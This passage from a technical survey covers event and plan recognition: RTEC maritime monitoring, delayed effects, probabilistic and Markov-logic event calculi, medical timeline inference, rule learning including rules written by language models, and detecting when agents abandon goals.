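Pitsikalis, Artikis and colleagues (2019), in *Composite Event Recognition for Maritime Monitoring*, worked with maritime experts on a wider set of patterns, which include trawling, towing another ship, drifting, loitering, and search and rescue. They applied RTEC to two collections of real signals:

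| Area | Period | Ships | Position signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the port of Brest, France | October 2015 to March 2016 | 5,000 | 18 million |
| European seas | January 2016 | 34,000 | 55 million |

A separate program processes the signals before they reach RTEC. It works out which ships are close together and when each one enters or leaves an area such as a fishing ground. It also marks the signals at which a ship turns, stops, changes speed or falls silent, and can discard the rest. In earlier tests by the same group, 70% to 80% of the signals could be discarded as redundant.

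One of the patterns detects ships that break the French speed limit of 5 knots within 300 metres of the coast. The activity starts when a ship in this zone reports a higher speed, and ends when it slows to the limit or leaves the zone. Other patterns use speed ranges that the experts helped to set, such as 1 to 9 knots for trawling. The thresholds therefore have a basis outside the recordings, unlike those for the CAVIAR videos. They are also stored separately from the rules, so a designer can adapt a pattern to another country's speed limit without rewriting it.

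The rules also treat missing observations more cautiously than inertia does. If a ship enters a protected area and then stops transmitting, under inertia it would still be recorded as inside until a signal showed that it had left. Pitsikalis and colleagues instead end the fluent "within the area" when the gap begins, because they do not want to assume anything about where a silent ship is. This avoids the kind of mistake in Kowalski's example of the book, but it also means that a ship can end its recorded presence in a protected area by switching off its transmitter. The system still records the gap, but does not connect it to the area unless another rule does so.

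### Effects that come later

Many activities end without a particular event to mark the end. A trawler that keeps turning is probably still fishing, but after several minutes without another turn it has probably finished. RTEC's start and end rules could represent only immediate effects. In 2025, Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis extended RTEC in *Reasoning over Streams of Events with Delayed Effects* so that an event can also change a fluent later.

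They use an online sale as an example. A merchant's price quote is open at first, then about to expire, and finally closed. The designer states each delay with a fact of this form:

```
fi(F = V, F = V2, R)
```

If fluent F takes the value V at time T, it will take the value V2 at time T + R, unless something ends V first. Suppose a quote becomes "about to expire" 5 minutes after a merchant offers a price, and closes 2 minutes later. If the merchant offers a price at minute 10, the quote becomes "about to expire" at minute 15 and closes at minute 17. If the customer accepts at minute 12, the quote closes immediately and the later changes do not happen.

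The designer can also specify that a repeated event restarts the delay. If the merchant repeats the offer at minute 13, the quote is then due to expire at minute 18 instead of 15. The trawler example needs the same option, because each new turn postpones the end of fishing. Kowalski suggested in 1992 that some properties should persist only for a limited time, and a delayed effect sets that limit precisely.

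Delays are hard to combine with a sliding window because the event that started the delay may be outside the window when the effect is due. The extended program therefore works out the least information it has to carry from one window to the next. In tests that included millions of ship positions, it was often at least ten times faster than competing systems. However, a delayed effect can change only the fluent that started the delay, and the program is not optimised for events that arrive out of order, one of the problems RTEC's windows were meant to handle.

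### Temporal Datalog

Other research groups have developed their own languages for recognising patterns in streams of events, which makes it hard to compare what the languages can express or how fast their programs run. *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (Mantenoglou, 2026) translates two of them, the event calculus with delayed effects and LARS, into a common language. LARS rules can refer directly to recent periods, as in "at some point in the last two minutes".

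The common language is a form of Datalog, a simple logic programming language often used with databases. Each rule has one time variable and can look back a fixed number of steps, but it cannot draw conclusions about the past. The radio from the earlier event calculus example needs two rules:

```
on(radio, T)  ← switch_on(radio, T−1)
on(radio, T)  ← on(radio, T−1), not switch_off(radio, T−1)
```

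The second rule expresses inertia one step at a time. If someone switches the radio on at 3 and off at 9, both these rules and the original axioms imply that it is on from 4 to 9. Mantenoglou proves that the translation preserves the value of every fluent at every time.

A delayed effect makes a rule longer, because the translation has to check every step of the delay for an event that would cancel it. A delay of three steps requires two checks. With one-second steps, a ten-minute delay requires 599, or twice as many if a repeated event can restart the delay.

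Mantenoglou also proposes a method for running the translated rules efficiently. The program builds a graph that shows which earlier results each rule can use, so that it does not repeat combinations it has already tried. It deletes a result once it is too old for any rule to use. The rules therefore determine how long the program keeps each result, whereas in RTEC the user has to choose a window. However, the method assumes that events arrive in order. Mantenoglou proves that the method gives the right answers but does not report any running times.

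### Continuous change

In the versions of the event calculus discussed so far, time advances in whole steps. This causes problems for quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in a sink. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that falls at a constant speed of 2 units per time step. If it is dropped from a height of 20 at time 10, it lands at time 20. If it is dropped from 21, it lands at time 20.5, but a program that uses only whole numbers calculates a height of 1 at time 20 and −1 at time 21, so it never finds the object on the ground.

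Smaller steps can help, but they make the program much larger. An ordinary answer set solver begins by copying each rule for every combination of values it might involve. A rule that mentions 1,000 possible times and 1,000 possible heights could need a million copies. Vašíček and colleagues use a hybrid solver that copies rules only for the moments when events happen, and a separate program for linear equations calculates the times and heights, including fractional values.

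In their tests, increasing the range of times and values did not affect the hybrid solver's running time. It used at most 30 megabytes of memory on these problems, while the ordinary solver used up to 50 gigabytes. Adding more events slowed the hybrid solver but hardly affected the ordinary one.

Vašíček and colleagues developed the method to check the requirements for safety-critical systems, where a short sequence of events can reveal a mistake. It would suit a recogniser with only a few observations, far apart in time, but not one that has to process millions of ship positions. Unlike RTEC, it can also use abduction. In one test problem, about a stolen car, the solver has to assume an event missing from the record.

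The method can represent only change at a constant rate. It also has to find the right number of events by trying one more each time. If no solution exists, it cannot detect this and stops only at a limit set by the user.

### Inferring events from medical records

Hospital records seldom include the start and end times of an illness or a course of treatment. They contain dated observations, such as test results and doses of a drug, from which doctors infer the rest. In *Inferring High-Level Events from Timestamped Data*, Awuklu, Bienvenu and colleagues (2026) found that medical experts have difficulty specifying when an event starts and ends, but can more easily say what shows that it is happening at a particular time. The paper's rules therefore use existence conditions instead of start conditions.

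For some events, such as a drug treatment that normally continues for life, one observation is enough, and the event persists by inertia until an ending condition is met. Other events need regular evidence. For a course of antibiotics, the system joins any two doses of the same drug that are no more than 48 hours apart. If a patient receives doses at hours 0, 24, 60 and 130, it infers one course from hour 0 to hour 60 and a separate one at hour 130, because the last gap is 70 hours. This 48-hour window is part of the event's definition, whereas RTEC uses its window to limit which data it considers.

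The designer also gives each rule a confidence level. A record that a nurse administered a drug is better evidence of treatment than a prescription, which the patient may never have used. Suppose the most reliable records indicate that a treatment lasted from day 2 to day 4, but adding less reliable ones extends it to days 1 to 7. The system cannot keep both as separate treatments, so it has to choose one. If a patient's data contain ten independent conflicts like this, there are 1,024 ways to resolve them.

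Awuklu and colleagues define several kinds of timeline for a patient. A consistent timeline keeps as many of the inferred basic events as it can without a conflict, in the sense that adding any other would create one. A preferred timeline also gives priority to the more reliable events. A cautious timeline is built only from basic events that every consistent timeline includes. They then determine how the computation grows as the patient's record gets longer, with the rules unchanged:

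| Task | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infer all events and ignore conflicts | None | Polynomial time |
| Check whether a timeline is consistent or preferred | None | coNP-complete |
| Check whether a timeline is consistent or preferred | No rule or constraint depends on the absence of an event | Polynomial time |
| Find the cautious timeline | The same | coNP-hard |
| Find the preferred and cautious timelines | The only conflicts are overlaps between versions of the same event, and all ending rules have the highest confidence | Polynomial time |

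No known algorithm solves every case of a coNP-complete or coNP-hard problem in polynomial time. The last row has only one preferred timeline. The program can find it by keeping all the most reliable events, then adding events from each lower level that do not overlap with them.

Awuklu and colleagues' program, HEVA, handles only conflicts between versions of the same event. It cannot yet enforce medical constraints, such as a rule that a patient does not receive two particular drugs at once. They tested it on the records of 322 lung cancer patients at Bordeaux University Hospital, with rules for six kinds of event. The records had a median of 45 observations. HEVA took a median of 0.31 seconds per patient to find all the consistent timelines, and never more than 5 seconds. Conflicts occurred in 295 of the records, but patients had only 3.4 consistent timelines on average, and at most 24.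 These results are encouraging for this disease, but the test did not include the constraints that can make the general problem hard.

Four medical experts also studied records from 30 of the patients, two per record. They usually agreed on whether an event had occurred but often disagreed on when it started, and their overall agreement averaged 61%. HEVA's agreement with individual experts ranged from 49% to 58%. This comparison favours HEVA, because for each expert the researchers used whichever consistent timeline best matched that expert's answers, which a doctor could not do without already knowing the answer.

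## Uncertain observations and learned activity definitions, 2010 to 2026

HEVA ranks records by reliability but does not calculate the probability of an event. Probabilities would also help in surveillance, where the software that labels the video may report that someone is walking when they are standing still. Even when every label is correct, the rule may not fit the case. For example, two friends who step apart to let someone in a wheelchair pass are still walking together, but a rule with a 34-pixel distance limit treats the activity as ended.

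Researchers in Athens built a separate version of the event calculus for each problem. One attaches probabilities to the observations and treats the rules as certain, while the other attaches weights to the rules and treats the observations as certain.

### Observations with probabilities

Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus*, wrote the event calculus in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each fact can have a probability. Their program, Prob-EC, uses much the same activity definitions as the earlier system for the CAVIAR videos, but its input can look like this:

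```
0.70 :: happensAt(walking(mike), 1)
0.46 :: happensAt(walking(sarah), 1)
```

The numbers are the detector's confidence in each label. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions. If Mike and Sarah are certainly close together and facing the same way, the probability that they start moving together at frame 1 is 0.70 × 0.46, or 0.322.

Inertia then carries this probability forward until there is another possible start or end. If P is the current probability that the fluent holds, it changes as follows:

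```
after a start with probability s:   P + s − P × s
after an end with probability e:    P × (1 − e)
```

The first formula gives the probability that the fluent already held or has just started. The second gives the probability that it held and has not ended. In the example from Skarlatidis and colleagues, the probability changes like this:

| Frame | What the detector reports | Probability afterwards |
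|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mike walking (0.70), Sarah walking (0.46) | 0.322 |
| 2 to 20 | Sarah moves on the spot, and Mike stays near her | 0.322 |
| 21 | Mike walking (0.69), Sarah walking (0.58) | 0.593 |
| 22 to 40 | Both keep walking | Rises to about 0.8 |
| 41 | Sarah walks away from Mike (0.32) | 0.544 |

Skarlatidis and colleagues count an activity as recognised when its probability is above 0.5. After frame 41, the probability of the pair's activity is still just above this threshold. A second report that Sarah is walking away, also with a probability of 0.32, would lower it to 0.37.

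Repeated weak evidence can therefore add up to a confident conclusion. This is reasonable if the reports are independent, but neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a detector that makes a mistake in one frame will probably repeat it in the next. Seven starts in a row with a probability of 0.1 each are enough to raise the activity's probability above 0.5, in less than a third of a second of video.

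Activities with only one start have the opposite problem. Someone puts down a suitcase once, so if the detector gives that event a probability of 0.4, the system will never recognise that the suitcase was left. If putting it down has a probability of 0.6 and picking it up only 0.1, the probability that the suitcase is unattended falls to 0.54 after the pickup, and the system continues to report it.

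### The test with added noise

People had labelled the CAVIAR videos, so the labels had no probabilities. Prob-EC gives the same results as the non-probabilistic version when every label has a probability of 1. Skarlatidis and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The scores were 0.72 for meeting, 0.64 for moving together, 0.56 for fighting and 0.15 for leaving an object.

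The last score looks much worse than the 2010 result, when the system found four of the five abandoned objects without a false alarm. This is mainly because the earlier test counted whole activities and this one counted frames. In one video, a person leaves an object at frame 946 and it stays there until frame 1354, but the annotators marked the activity as over at frame 996, so the remaining 358 frames count as false alarms.

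To imitate an unreliable detector, the researchers added random probabilities at 16 levels of noise. The non-probabilistic version needs definite facts, so they gave it only the observations with a probability above 0.5, as if these were certain. They ran three series of tests:

| What they made uncertain | Result |
|---|---|
| Short-term activities | Prob-EC did better on meeting, moving together and fighting, and equally well on leaving an object |
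| Also positions and directions | Prob-EC did better on meeting, and on fighting at some noise levels; both did badly on moving together |
| Also false reports of people walking | Much the same, but the non-probabilistic version had some extra false alarms |

Prob-EC did well where an activity had many possible starts and each start depended on few uncertain facts. For example, the conditions for two people to start a meeting may hold for many frames in a row, so the probability of a meeting rises above 0.5 even if each frame provides only weak evidence, which the non-probabilistic version has already discarded.

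When positions and directions are uncertain, recognising the activity "moving together" depends on six uncertain facts. If the detector is 80% confident of each, multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.26 chance that all six are true. The non-probabilistic version would accept all six and recognise the activity. The figure of 0.26 is too low if the facts tend to be right or wrong together, as they may be when a single camera supplies them all.

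False reports affect the non-probabilistic version more severely because a single one can start an activity that then persists by inertia, while Prob-EC needs a series of them to start one. Prob-EC was also less sensitive to the choice of limit, because most of its probabilities were either below 0.3 or above 0.7.

A brief dip in probability below the limit would split one activity into two. *Reasoning over Complex Temporal Specifications and Noisy Data Streams* covers another version, PIEC, which evaluates whole intervals by their average probability. If the probabilities in four successive frames are 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is 0.625, so PIEC can report one unbroken activity.

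### The same probabilities, calculated faster

Prob-EC is too slow for large streams of data. For each query, ProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. *A Tensor-Based Probabilistic Event Calculus* (Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras, 2025) reports that this step took about 98% of Prob-EC's running time in tests.

Their own program compiles the rules for each fluent only once. It relies on the fact that the probability at one time-point is a simple function of the probability at the one before:

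```
h(t+1) = s(t) + d(t) × h(t)
```

Here h is the probability that the fluent holds, and s and d depend only on the observations at time t. Suppose the probability that two people are moving together is 0.2, and the probability that each is walking is 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other. If they are certainly close and facing the same way, s is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and d is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The new probability that they are moving together is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.344.

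Each pair of people has one such equation for every time-point. The program stores the numbers in tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions, and solves all the equations together. Most pairs of people are never near each other, so most entries are zero, and the program saves time by skipping them.

Tsilionis and colleagues prove that their program computes the same probabilities as Prob-EC. In tests on noisy versions of the CAVIAR data and on ship signals from the area around Brest, it was faster than Prob-EC by orders of magnitude. It worked best with windows of 512 time-points, while Prob-EC ran out of memory with windows longer than four. Because it computes the same probabilities, their program also assumes that observations are independent.

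### Rules with weights

The other version of the event calculus, MLN-EC, is for definitions that are only roughly right. Skarlatidis, Paliouras and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition*, based it on Markov logic, in which every rule can have a weight. A possible history that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible:

```
P(history)  is proportional to  exp(total weight of the rule instances it satisfies)
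```

A rule instance is a rule applied to particular people at a particular time. If a rule has a weight of 2, each violated instance makes a history about 7.4 times less probable, since e² is about 7.4. A rule with infinite weight is a hard rule, and any history that violates it has probability zero. A program can learn the weights from labelled examples.

Markov logic doesn't use negation as failure, so inertia requires an extra assumption. Without it, an activity might start or end at any moment for a reason not covered by the rules. Skarlatidis and colleagues assume that the listed conditions for starting and ending an activity are the only ones, much as Kautz assumed that a plan library was complete.

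The designer can then choose how strong inertia should be. There are two inertia rules: a fluent that holds continues to hold, and a fluent that does not hold continues not to hold. Suppose two people are certainly meeting at time 0 and nothing relevant happens afterwards. If both inertia rules have the same weight, the formula gives these probabilities that the meeting is still going on:

| Time steps later | Both weights 2 | Both weights 4 | Hard rules |
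|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |

The probability approaches 0.5, so it no longer indicates whether the meeting is going on. If only the first rule has a weight and the second stays hard, the probability falls towards 0. This suits activities that have probably ended if there is no fresh evidence of them. It is a gradual alternative to Kowalski's suggestion of limiting how long a property persists.

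### Results with weighted rules

Skarlatidis and colleagues tested three settings on the parts of the CAVIAR videos that show people meeting or moving together. All three settings used learned weights for the rules for starting and ending an activity, and they differed only in how they treated inertia. The researchers compared these settings with the non-probabilistic event calculus and with a conditional random field, a statistical model that learns from labelled sequences without hand-written rules.

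The probabilistic methods can produce results in two ways. They can calculate a probability for each frame and apply a limit of 0.5, or they can find the single most probable history for the whole sequence. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Moving together, by frame | Moving together, whole sequence | Meeting, by frame | Meeting, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-probabilistic | 0.75 | – | 0.76 | – |
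| Hard inertia | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Soft inertia for activities that hold | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft inertia throughout | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Conditional random field | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Learned weights helped in recognizing when people were moving together because the hand-written rules ended the activity too easily, for example when two people drifted slightly too far apart for a few frames. With the weights, such a separation counted less strongly as the end of the activity.

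Meeting scores low with hard inertia for a different reason. The rules do not end a meeting when the two people walk off together, so hard inertia keeps it going, but the annotators never marked both activities at once. Training could reduce this conflict only by giving very low weights to the rules that start a meeting, so the program missed most meetings. With soft inertia, the probability of a meeting falls while the people walk.

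Making every rule soft gave worse results. Skarlatidis and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of weights, which would need more training data.

The conditional random field was best at recognising meetings, partly because it was not tied to the 25-pixel limit in the rules. But when the researchers deleted all observations for 20 frames at a time, starting at random points, its F1 score for moving together fell from 0.80 to 0.53, while the best version of MLN-EC stayed at about 0.83. The conditional random field had learned how activities continue from complete recordings, whereas MLN-EC had inertia as a general rule.

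Unlike Prob-EC, MLN-EC does not assume that observations are independent, but it usually has to estimate probabilities by sampling. Skarlatidis and colleagues rewrote the axioms to keep the calculation manageable. Tsilionis and colleagues still consider the method unsuitable for continuous recognition because the networks of rule instances become too large.

### Kautz's theory in Markov logic

Kautz also turned to Markov logic. Song, Kautz and colleagues (2013), in *A General Framework for Recognizing Complex Events in Markov Logic*, kept abstraction and decomposition but turned several strict assumptions of the 1991 theory into defaults:

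| 1991 theory | 2013 version |
|---|---|
| A plan includes all its steps | A plan normally includes all its steps (weight 10) |
| Every event is an End event or a step of a larger event | An event is normally a step of a larger event (weight 10) |
| The known kinds of an event type are the only ones | An event normally belongs to a known kind (weight 10) |
| There are as few End events as possible | Each event has a negative weight that depends on its type |

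Breaking a default of weight 10 once makes an explanation about 22,000 times less probable. The recogniser can therefore leave a stray action unexplained if the alternatives are even less probable, whereas the old theory required a plan for every action.

The negative weights make the recogniser less likely to assume events without evidence and also represent how common each event is. Weights based on the earlier prior probabilities would again favour the two innocent plans in the gun-and-bank example.

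Song and colleagues tested the method on recordings of people making tea. A depth camera tracked each person's hands and objects such as the kettle and cup. The system used this tracking data to derive fluents such as "the kettle is tilted" and "the kettle is directly above the cup", and then simple events such as pouring. This addresses the gap between perception and plan recognition that Kautz pointed out in 1991.

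In five sessions, the F1 score for the simple events was 0.65. After the recogniser had fitted them into a plan for making tea, filled in missing steps and set aside events that did not belong, the score for the reconstructed plan was 0.89. Knowledge of a plan can therefore make up for a poor detector, but the sessions did not test whether the system can tell plans apart, because everyone was making tea. Song and colleagues set the weights by hand.

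Another test started from human labels and hid some of the simple events. With half of the simple events visible, the recogniser inferred 81% of everything that had happened, but with 70% visible it inferred only 72%. More evidence should normally help, so the individual percentages are probably not very reliable.

### Recognising what a cook intends

Acciaro, D'Asaro and Rossi (2021), in *Predicting humans*, used Prob-EC to recognise intentions in a kitchen. They distinguish event recognition, which detects what people are doing now, such as meeting each other, from intention recognition, which detects what someone means to do in the near future, such as preparing a salad.

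Their system has two cameras, each with a neural network that classifies the images. One network identifies the object the cook is handling, such as milk or a knife. The other identifies the cook's pose, which shows whether the cook is taking, pouring or cutting something. The system collects several results, keeps the most frequent action and passes it to Prob-EC with the networks' confidence.

The rules also have probabilities. In simplified form, two of them are:

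```
0.2 :: initiatedAt(breakfast = true, T)  ←  take(milk, T)
0.5 :: initiatedAt(breakfast = true, T)  ←  take_and_pour(milk, T)
```

The system therefore combines both kinds of uncertainty. If the networks assign a probability of 0.84 to the cook taking something and 0.86 to that thing being milk, the first rule gives breakfast a probability of 0.2 × 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.14.

Acciaro and colleagues describe three demonstrations with five possible intentions. In the first, the cook takes water, pours it and takes pasta. Pasta with tomato sauce and pasta with pesto are equally likely until the cook takes the pesto. In the second, the cook holds the milk for four time-points, and breakfast becomes more likely at each one. In the third, a cook making breakfast stops to read the label on a jar of pesto, and the object network misclassifies something as an orange, but breakfast has the highest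 probability throughout.

These demonstrations show that the parts work together, but Acciaro and colleagues left a systematic test of accuracy for later. The second demonstration also shows a weakness of repeated starts. With the first rule alone, holding the milk for four time-points would raise the probability of breakfast from 0.2 to 0.59, even though the person may only be looking for the expiry date.

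Evidence for one intention also does not count against another. Taking the pesto raises the probability of pasta with pesto but does not lower that of pasta with tomato sauce. Acciaro and colleagues chose this because a cook may return to an unfinished dish, but as a result the system cannot recognise that someone has given up. Formally, "breakfast" is a fluent with start rules, just like "moving together", and it counts as an intention only because the designer knows what people usually do with milk.

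### Learning rules from labelled recordings

People wrote the rules in all these systems. Inductive logic programming can learn them from examples. The learner receives background knowledge, observations, and labels that show when an activity was happening, then searches for rules that agree with the labels.

To define the activity "moving together", a learning program might start with the rule that any two people start moving together at any time. This rule covers every positive example but also every negative one, so the program tries adding conditions. Requiring both people to be walking removes many of the false alarms, and requiring them to be close together removes more. The program stops when further conditions would lose too many correct cases. A person can read and correct the resulting rule.

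The event calculus makes the search for rules harder because the labels show when an activity holds, while the rules must define when it starts and ends. If annotators marked an activity from frame 30 to frame 90, the learner has to find conditions that could have started it just before frame 30 and ended it near frame 90. The activity continues to hold between those points by inertia.

Early learners needed all the examples at once, which is impractical for an endless stream. *Semi-Supervised Online Structure Learning for Composite Event Recognition* (2018) discusses two online learners. OLED, which Katzouris and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds event calculus definitions in a single pass over the data, but its rules have no probabilities. OSLα learns weighted rules for Markov logic.

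Both learners need labels, and labelling video frame by frame is slow. The 2018 study therefore uses semi-supervised learning, in which people label some of the examples and a program labels the rest. The program treats the examples as points in a graph and connects similar ones. One method, graph-cut minimisation, splits the points into positive and negative examples, separating as few similar pairs as possible. A variation gives each unlabelled example a weighted average of its neighbours' values.

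Suppose an unlabelled frame shows two people walking side by side. Its similarity is 0.8 to a frame labelled "moving together" and 0.2 to one labelled "not moving together". If the labels count as 1 and −1, the average weighted by similarity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is positive, so the program labels the frame "moving together". The learner can then use it like any other example.

The labels that people supply matter more in this method because a mistake in them can spread to similar frames. A learner trained on the CAVIAR labels may therefore copy their inconsistencies.

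### Definitions written by language models

Language models can produce rules without labelled examples. A person describes an activity in ordinary language, and the model translates the description into rules. RTEC then applies the rules to the stream, because running the language model on the stream itself would be slow and expensive.

Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2025) introduced such a method in *Prompting LLMs for the Run-Time Event Calculus* and designed it for activities at sea. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, extended it to other subjects. The newer method, genRTEC, gives the model a series of prompts:

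| Prompt | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| R | The predicates of RTEC and their meanings | Once |
| S | The form that rules must take, with worked examples | Once |
| E | The events that can occur | Once for each subject |
| B | Background knowledge, if there is any | Once for each subject |
| G | A description of one activity or property to define | Once for each definition |

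The worked examples all came from the maritime rules. For the other subjects, the model received no examples and no corrections.

Kouvaras and colleagues found that descriptions worked best when they stated when a property starts and stops, or what has to be true while it lasts, and numbered the conditions if there were several. If two definitions depended on each other, the researchers also had to tell the model that one of them would come later, because otherwise it tended to write rules that contradicted one another.

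The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer among the newest models. Each model wrote rules five times for seven subjects: negotiation, voting, argumentation, ship monitoring, city transport, the activities in the CAVIAR videos, and medical guidelines.

The researchers used two methods to compare the generated rules with rules written by experts. The first is a similarity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how much work it would take to correct the generated rules. To calculate it, they paired each generated rule with an expert rule so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then compared the paired rules condition by condition. Two conditions have a similarity of 0 if they use different predicates or different numbers of arguments. Otherwise, their similarity depends on how many of their arguments match.

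The second measure compares the rules' output. RTEC applies both sets of rules to the same data, and an F1 score measures how well the resulting intervals agree. Rules can have a perfect F1 score without being identical to the expert's.

At least one model had a perfect or almost perfect F1 score for each of the six subjects with available data. Claude had a perfect score for negotiation, voting, city transport and the CAVIAR activities, and an almost perfect score for ships. GPT-5 had a perfect score for argumentation. There were no data for the medical guidelines, but the generated rules were almost identical to the expert ones.

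The evaluation judged the generated rules by the expert rules, not by what people had seen in the videos. A perfect score on the CAVIAR activities therefore means that the generated rules make the same mistakes as the expert rules, including any false alarms.

The remaining errors were of four main kinds:

- **"And" instead of "or".** In the argumentation rules, a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects. Claude sometimes required both, so far fewer concessions took effect.
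- **Missing rules.** Gemini left out the rule that clears everyone's vote when a new round begins. By inertia, old votes could then carry over and affect the next result.
- **Extra arguments.** In the negotiation rules, a consumer has to send a payment order to a server. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes included the merchant in this obligation as well. The intervals were still correct, but they no longer matched the expert's by name, which lowered the F1 score, and RTEC had to consider many more combinations.
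- **Unnecessary rules and conditions.** GPT-5 wrote rules to end each stage of a vote, although RTEC ends a stage automatically when the next one begins. These did no harm beyond a slight loss of speed.

A missing rule or a wrong "and" is the most serious kind of error because the program still runs and its output can look plausible. Someone who cannot read the rules would have to spot the mistake in the output.

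The models may also have seen some of the answers before, because the expert rules for five of the seven subjects, including the CAVIAR activities, are publicly available. Kouvaras and colleagues wrote their own rules for the other two, argumentation and medical guidelines, and did not publish them. The good results on those two are therefore better evidence that the models can translate a new description.

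The descriptions were also very precise. The voting description, for example, states which action moves a motion to each stage and which stage the motion must be in beforehand. With the language model, the expert doesn't have to learn RTEC's notation but still has to decide exactly what counts as the activity.

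## Agents that interrupt, drop or change their goals

Suppose someone gets a gun to go hunting, cancels the trip because of rain, and goes to the bank to cash a check. Kautz's recogniser, which selects the explanation with the fewest plans, infers a bank robbery. Even if it is then told that there was no robbery, it wrongly predicts a trip to the woods, because every hunting plan in its library includes one.

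Prior probabilities can prevent the first mistake, at least for a while. The recogniser of Goldman and colleagues initially treats hunting as more probable than robbery. Each time the person does something other than go to the woods, hunting becomes less probable, and robbery becomes more probable because the gun still has to be explained. The recogniser therefore becomes increasingly likely to mistake someone who has only changed their mind about hunting for a robber.

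A preference for few goals also fails in medicine. In an example from *A Bias Towards Relevance*, a doctor treating a patient with multiple injuries has several goals that affect one another and change over time. The paper's recogniser, part of the decision-support system TraumAID 2.0, prefers goals that are relevant in the circumstances and ranks them on a four-level scale with the help of a planner. This makes new goals easier to accept, but a recogniser also needs a way to tell when an old one has ended.

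### Detecting an abandoned goal

Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, proposed a method for recognising when an agent has abandoned a plan or goal, and their patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), explains it in detail. Without such a method, a recogniser accumulates unfinished plans, and looking for ways to complete them slows down the rest of its work. Some earlier systems considered only the agent's current goal. Others assumed that the agent would always return to an interrupted goal, or relied on the agent to report that it had given up, which a computer intruder has no reason to do honestly.

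The most direct solution would be to let the agent drop any combination of its goals after each action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten goals, and someone would have to supply a probability for each. Geib and Goldman instead assume that the agent still has all its goals until its behaviour makes this hard to believe. As in the earlier model, the agent picks each action from the pending set of currently possible actions. If goal G is still active, the probability that none of the actions from time s to time t serves it is:

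```
(1 − m(s)/n(s)) × … × (1 − m(t)/n(t))
```

Here n(i) is the number of pending actions at time i, and m(i) is the number of those that contribute to G. The formula treats all pending actions as equally likely, though the method would also work with other probabilities. When the result falls below a threshold the user chooses, the recogniser marks G as abandoned and removes its actions from the pending set.

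In an example from the patent application, one plan consists of actions a, b and c in that order, and another consists only of action g. The agent performs a, b, g and g, so it must have been following the first plan once and the second plan twice. After b, the pending actions are c and two instances of g, so the probability of not choosing c is 2/3. After the first g, only c and one g are pending, so the probability is 1/2. The probability of not choosing c either time is therefore 1/3, which is too high to conclude that the agent has abandoned the first plan.

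The evidence builds up faster if a larger share of the pending actions serves the goal. If the share is one half, five actions that do not serve the goal bring the probability below 0.05. If the share is one in ten, it takes 29 such actions.

In the gun-and-bank example, suppose the person goes on from the bank to a long errand whose steps have a fixed order. With the same illustrative priors as before and a threshold of 0.05, the method has this effect:

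| Steps of the errand so far | Probability of no trip to the woods if the hunt is still on | Hunt and check against robbery, without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 444 to 1 | 444 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 111 to 1 | 111 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 28 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 7 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.9 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

After the fourth step, the recogniser marks the hunt as abandoned and no longer predicts a trip to the woods, so the remaining steps don't count against the innocent explanation. Without this method, robbery becomes the better explanation at the ninth step.

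The probability in the formula is not the probability that the agent has dropped the goal, which also depends on how often agents do so. Suppose half of an agent's actions should serve goal A, and five in a row do not. If A is still active, the probability of this is 1/32. If there was a 10% chance that the agent had dropped A before those five actions, Bayes' rule gives:

```
0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/32)  =  0.78
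```

The probability of abandonment therefore rises from 10% to about 78%. If it had started at 1%, it would have risen to only 24%. A threshold of 0.05 treats both cases as abandonment because it is compared only with the 1/32. Geib and Goldman avoided using priors here because obtaining them would take substantial effort.

The method also cannot distinguish an agent that has dropped a plan from one that has put it aside for a long second task, because both produce the same observations. If the agent later returns to the plan, the recogniser will already have removed the next step from the pending set. Missed observations can also make an active goal look abandoned. Because the method counts actions rather than elapsed time, an agent that falls asleep halfway through a plan provides no evidence of abandonment.

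Han and Pereira describe the test of the method as rather small. It covered three intentions and measured only how accurately the program recognised abandonment, not whether this helped it recognise the goals the agent had kept.

### Life cycles for activities and goals

A recogniser with only the states "active" and "abandoned" cannot represent an agent that pauses and then carries on. *Activity Recognition for an Agent-oriented Personal Health System* (Kafalı, Romero and Stathis, 2014) defines a fuller set of states in the event calculus. The paper's program runs on the phone of a person with diabetes and uses data from wearable sensors.

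They represent an activity as a fluent with a name, its participants and a goal. The goal is also a fluent:

```
activity(walking, john, at_home) = active
goal(at_home, john) = active
```

Each has its own life cycle. In the general design, a change in the goal leads to a change in the activity:

| What happens to the goal | New state of the goal | What happens to the activity | New state of the activity |
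|---|---|---|---|
| The person adopts it | Active | It starts, once a suitable action occurs | Active |
| Another goal takes over for a while | Deactivated | The person suspends it | Suspended |
| The person returns to it | Active | The person resumes it | Active |
| The person drops it | Dropped | It is interrupted | Interrupted |
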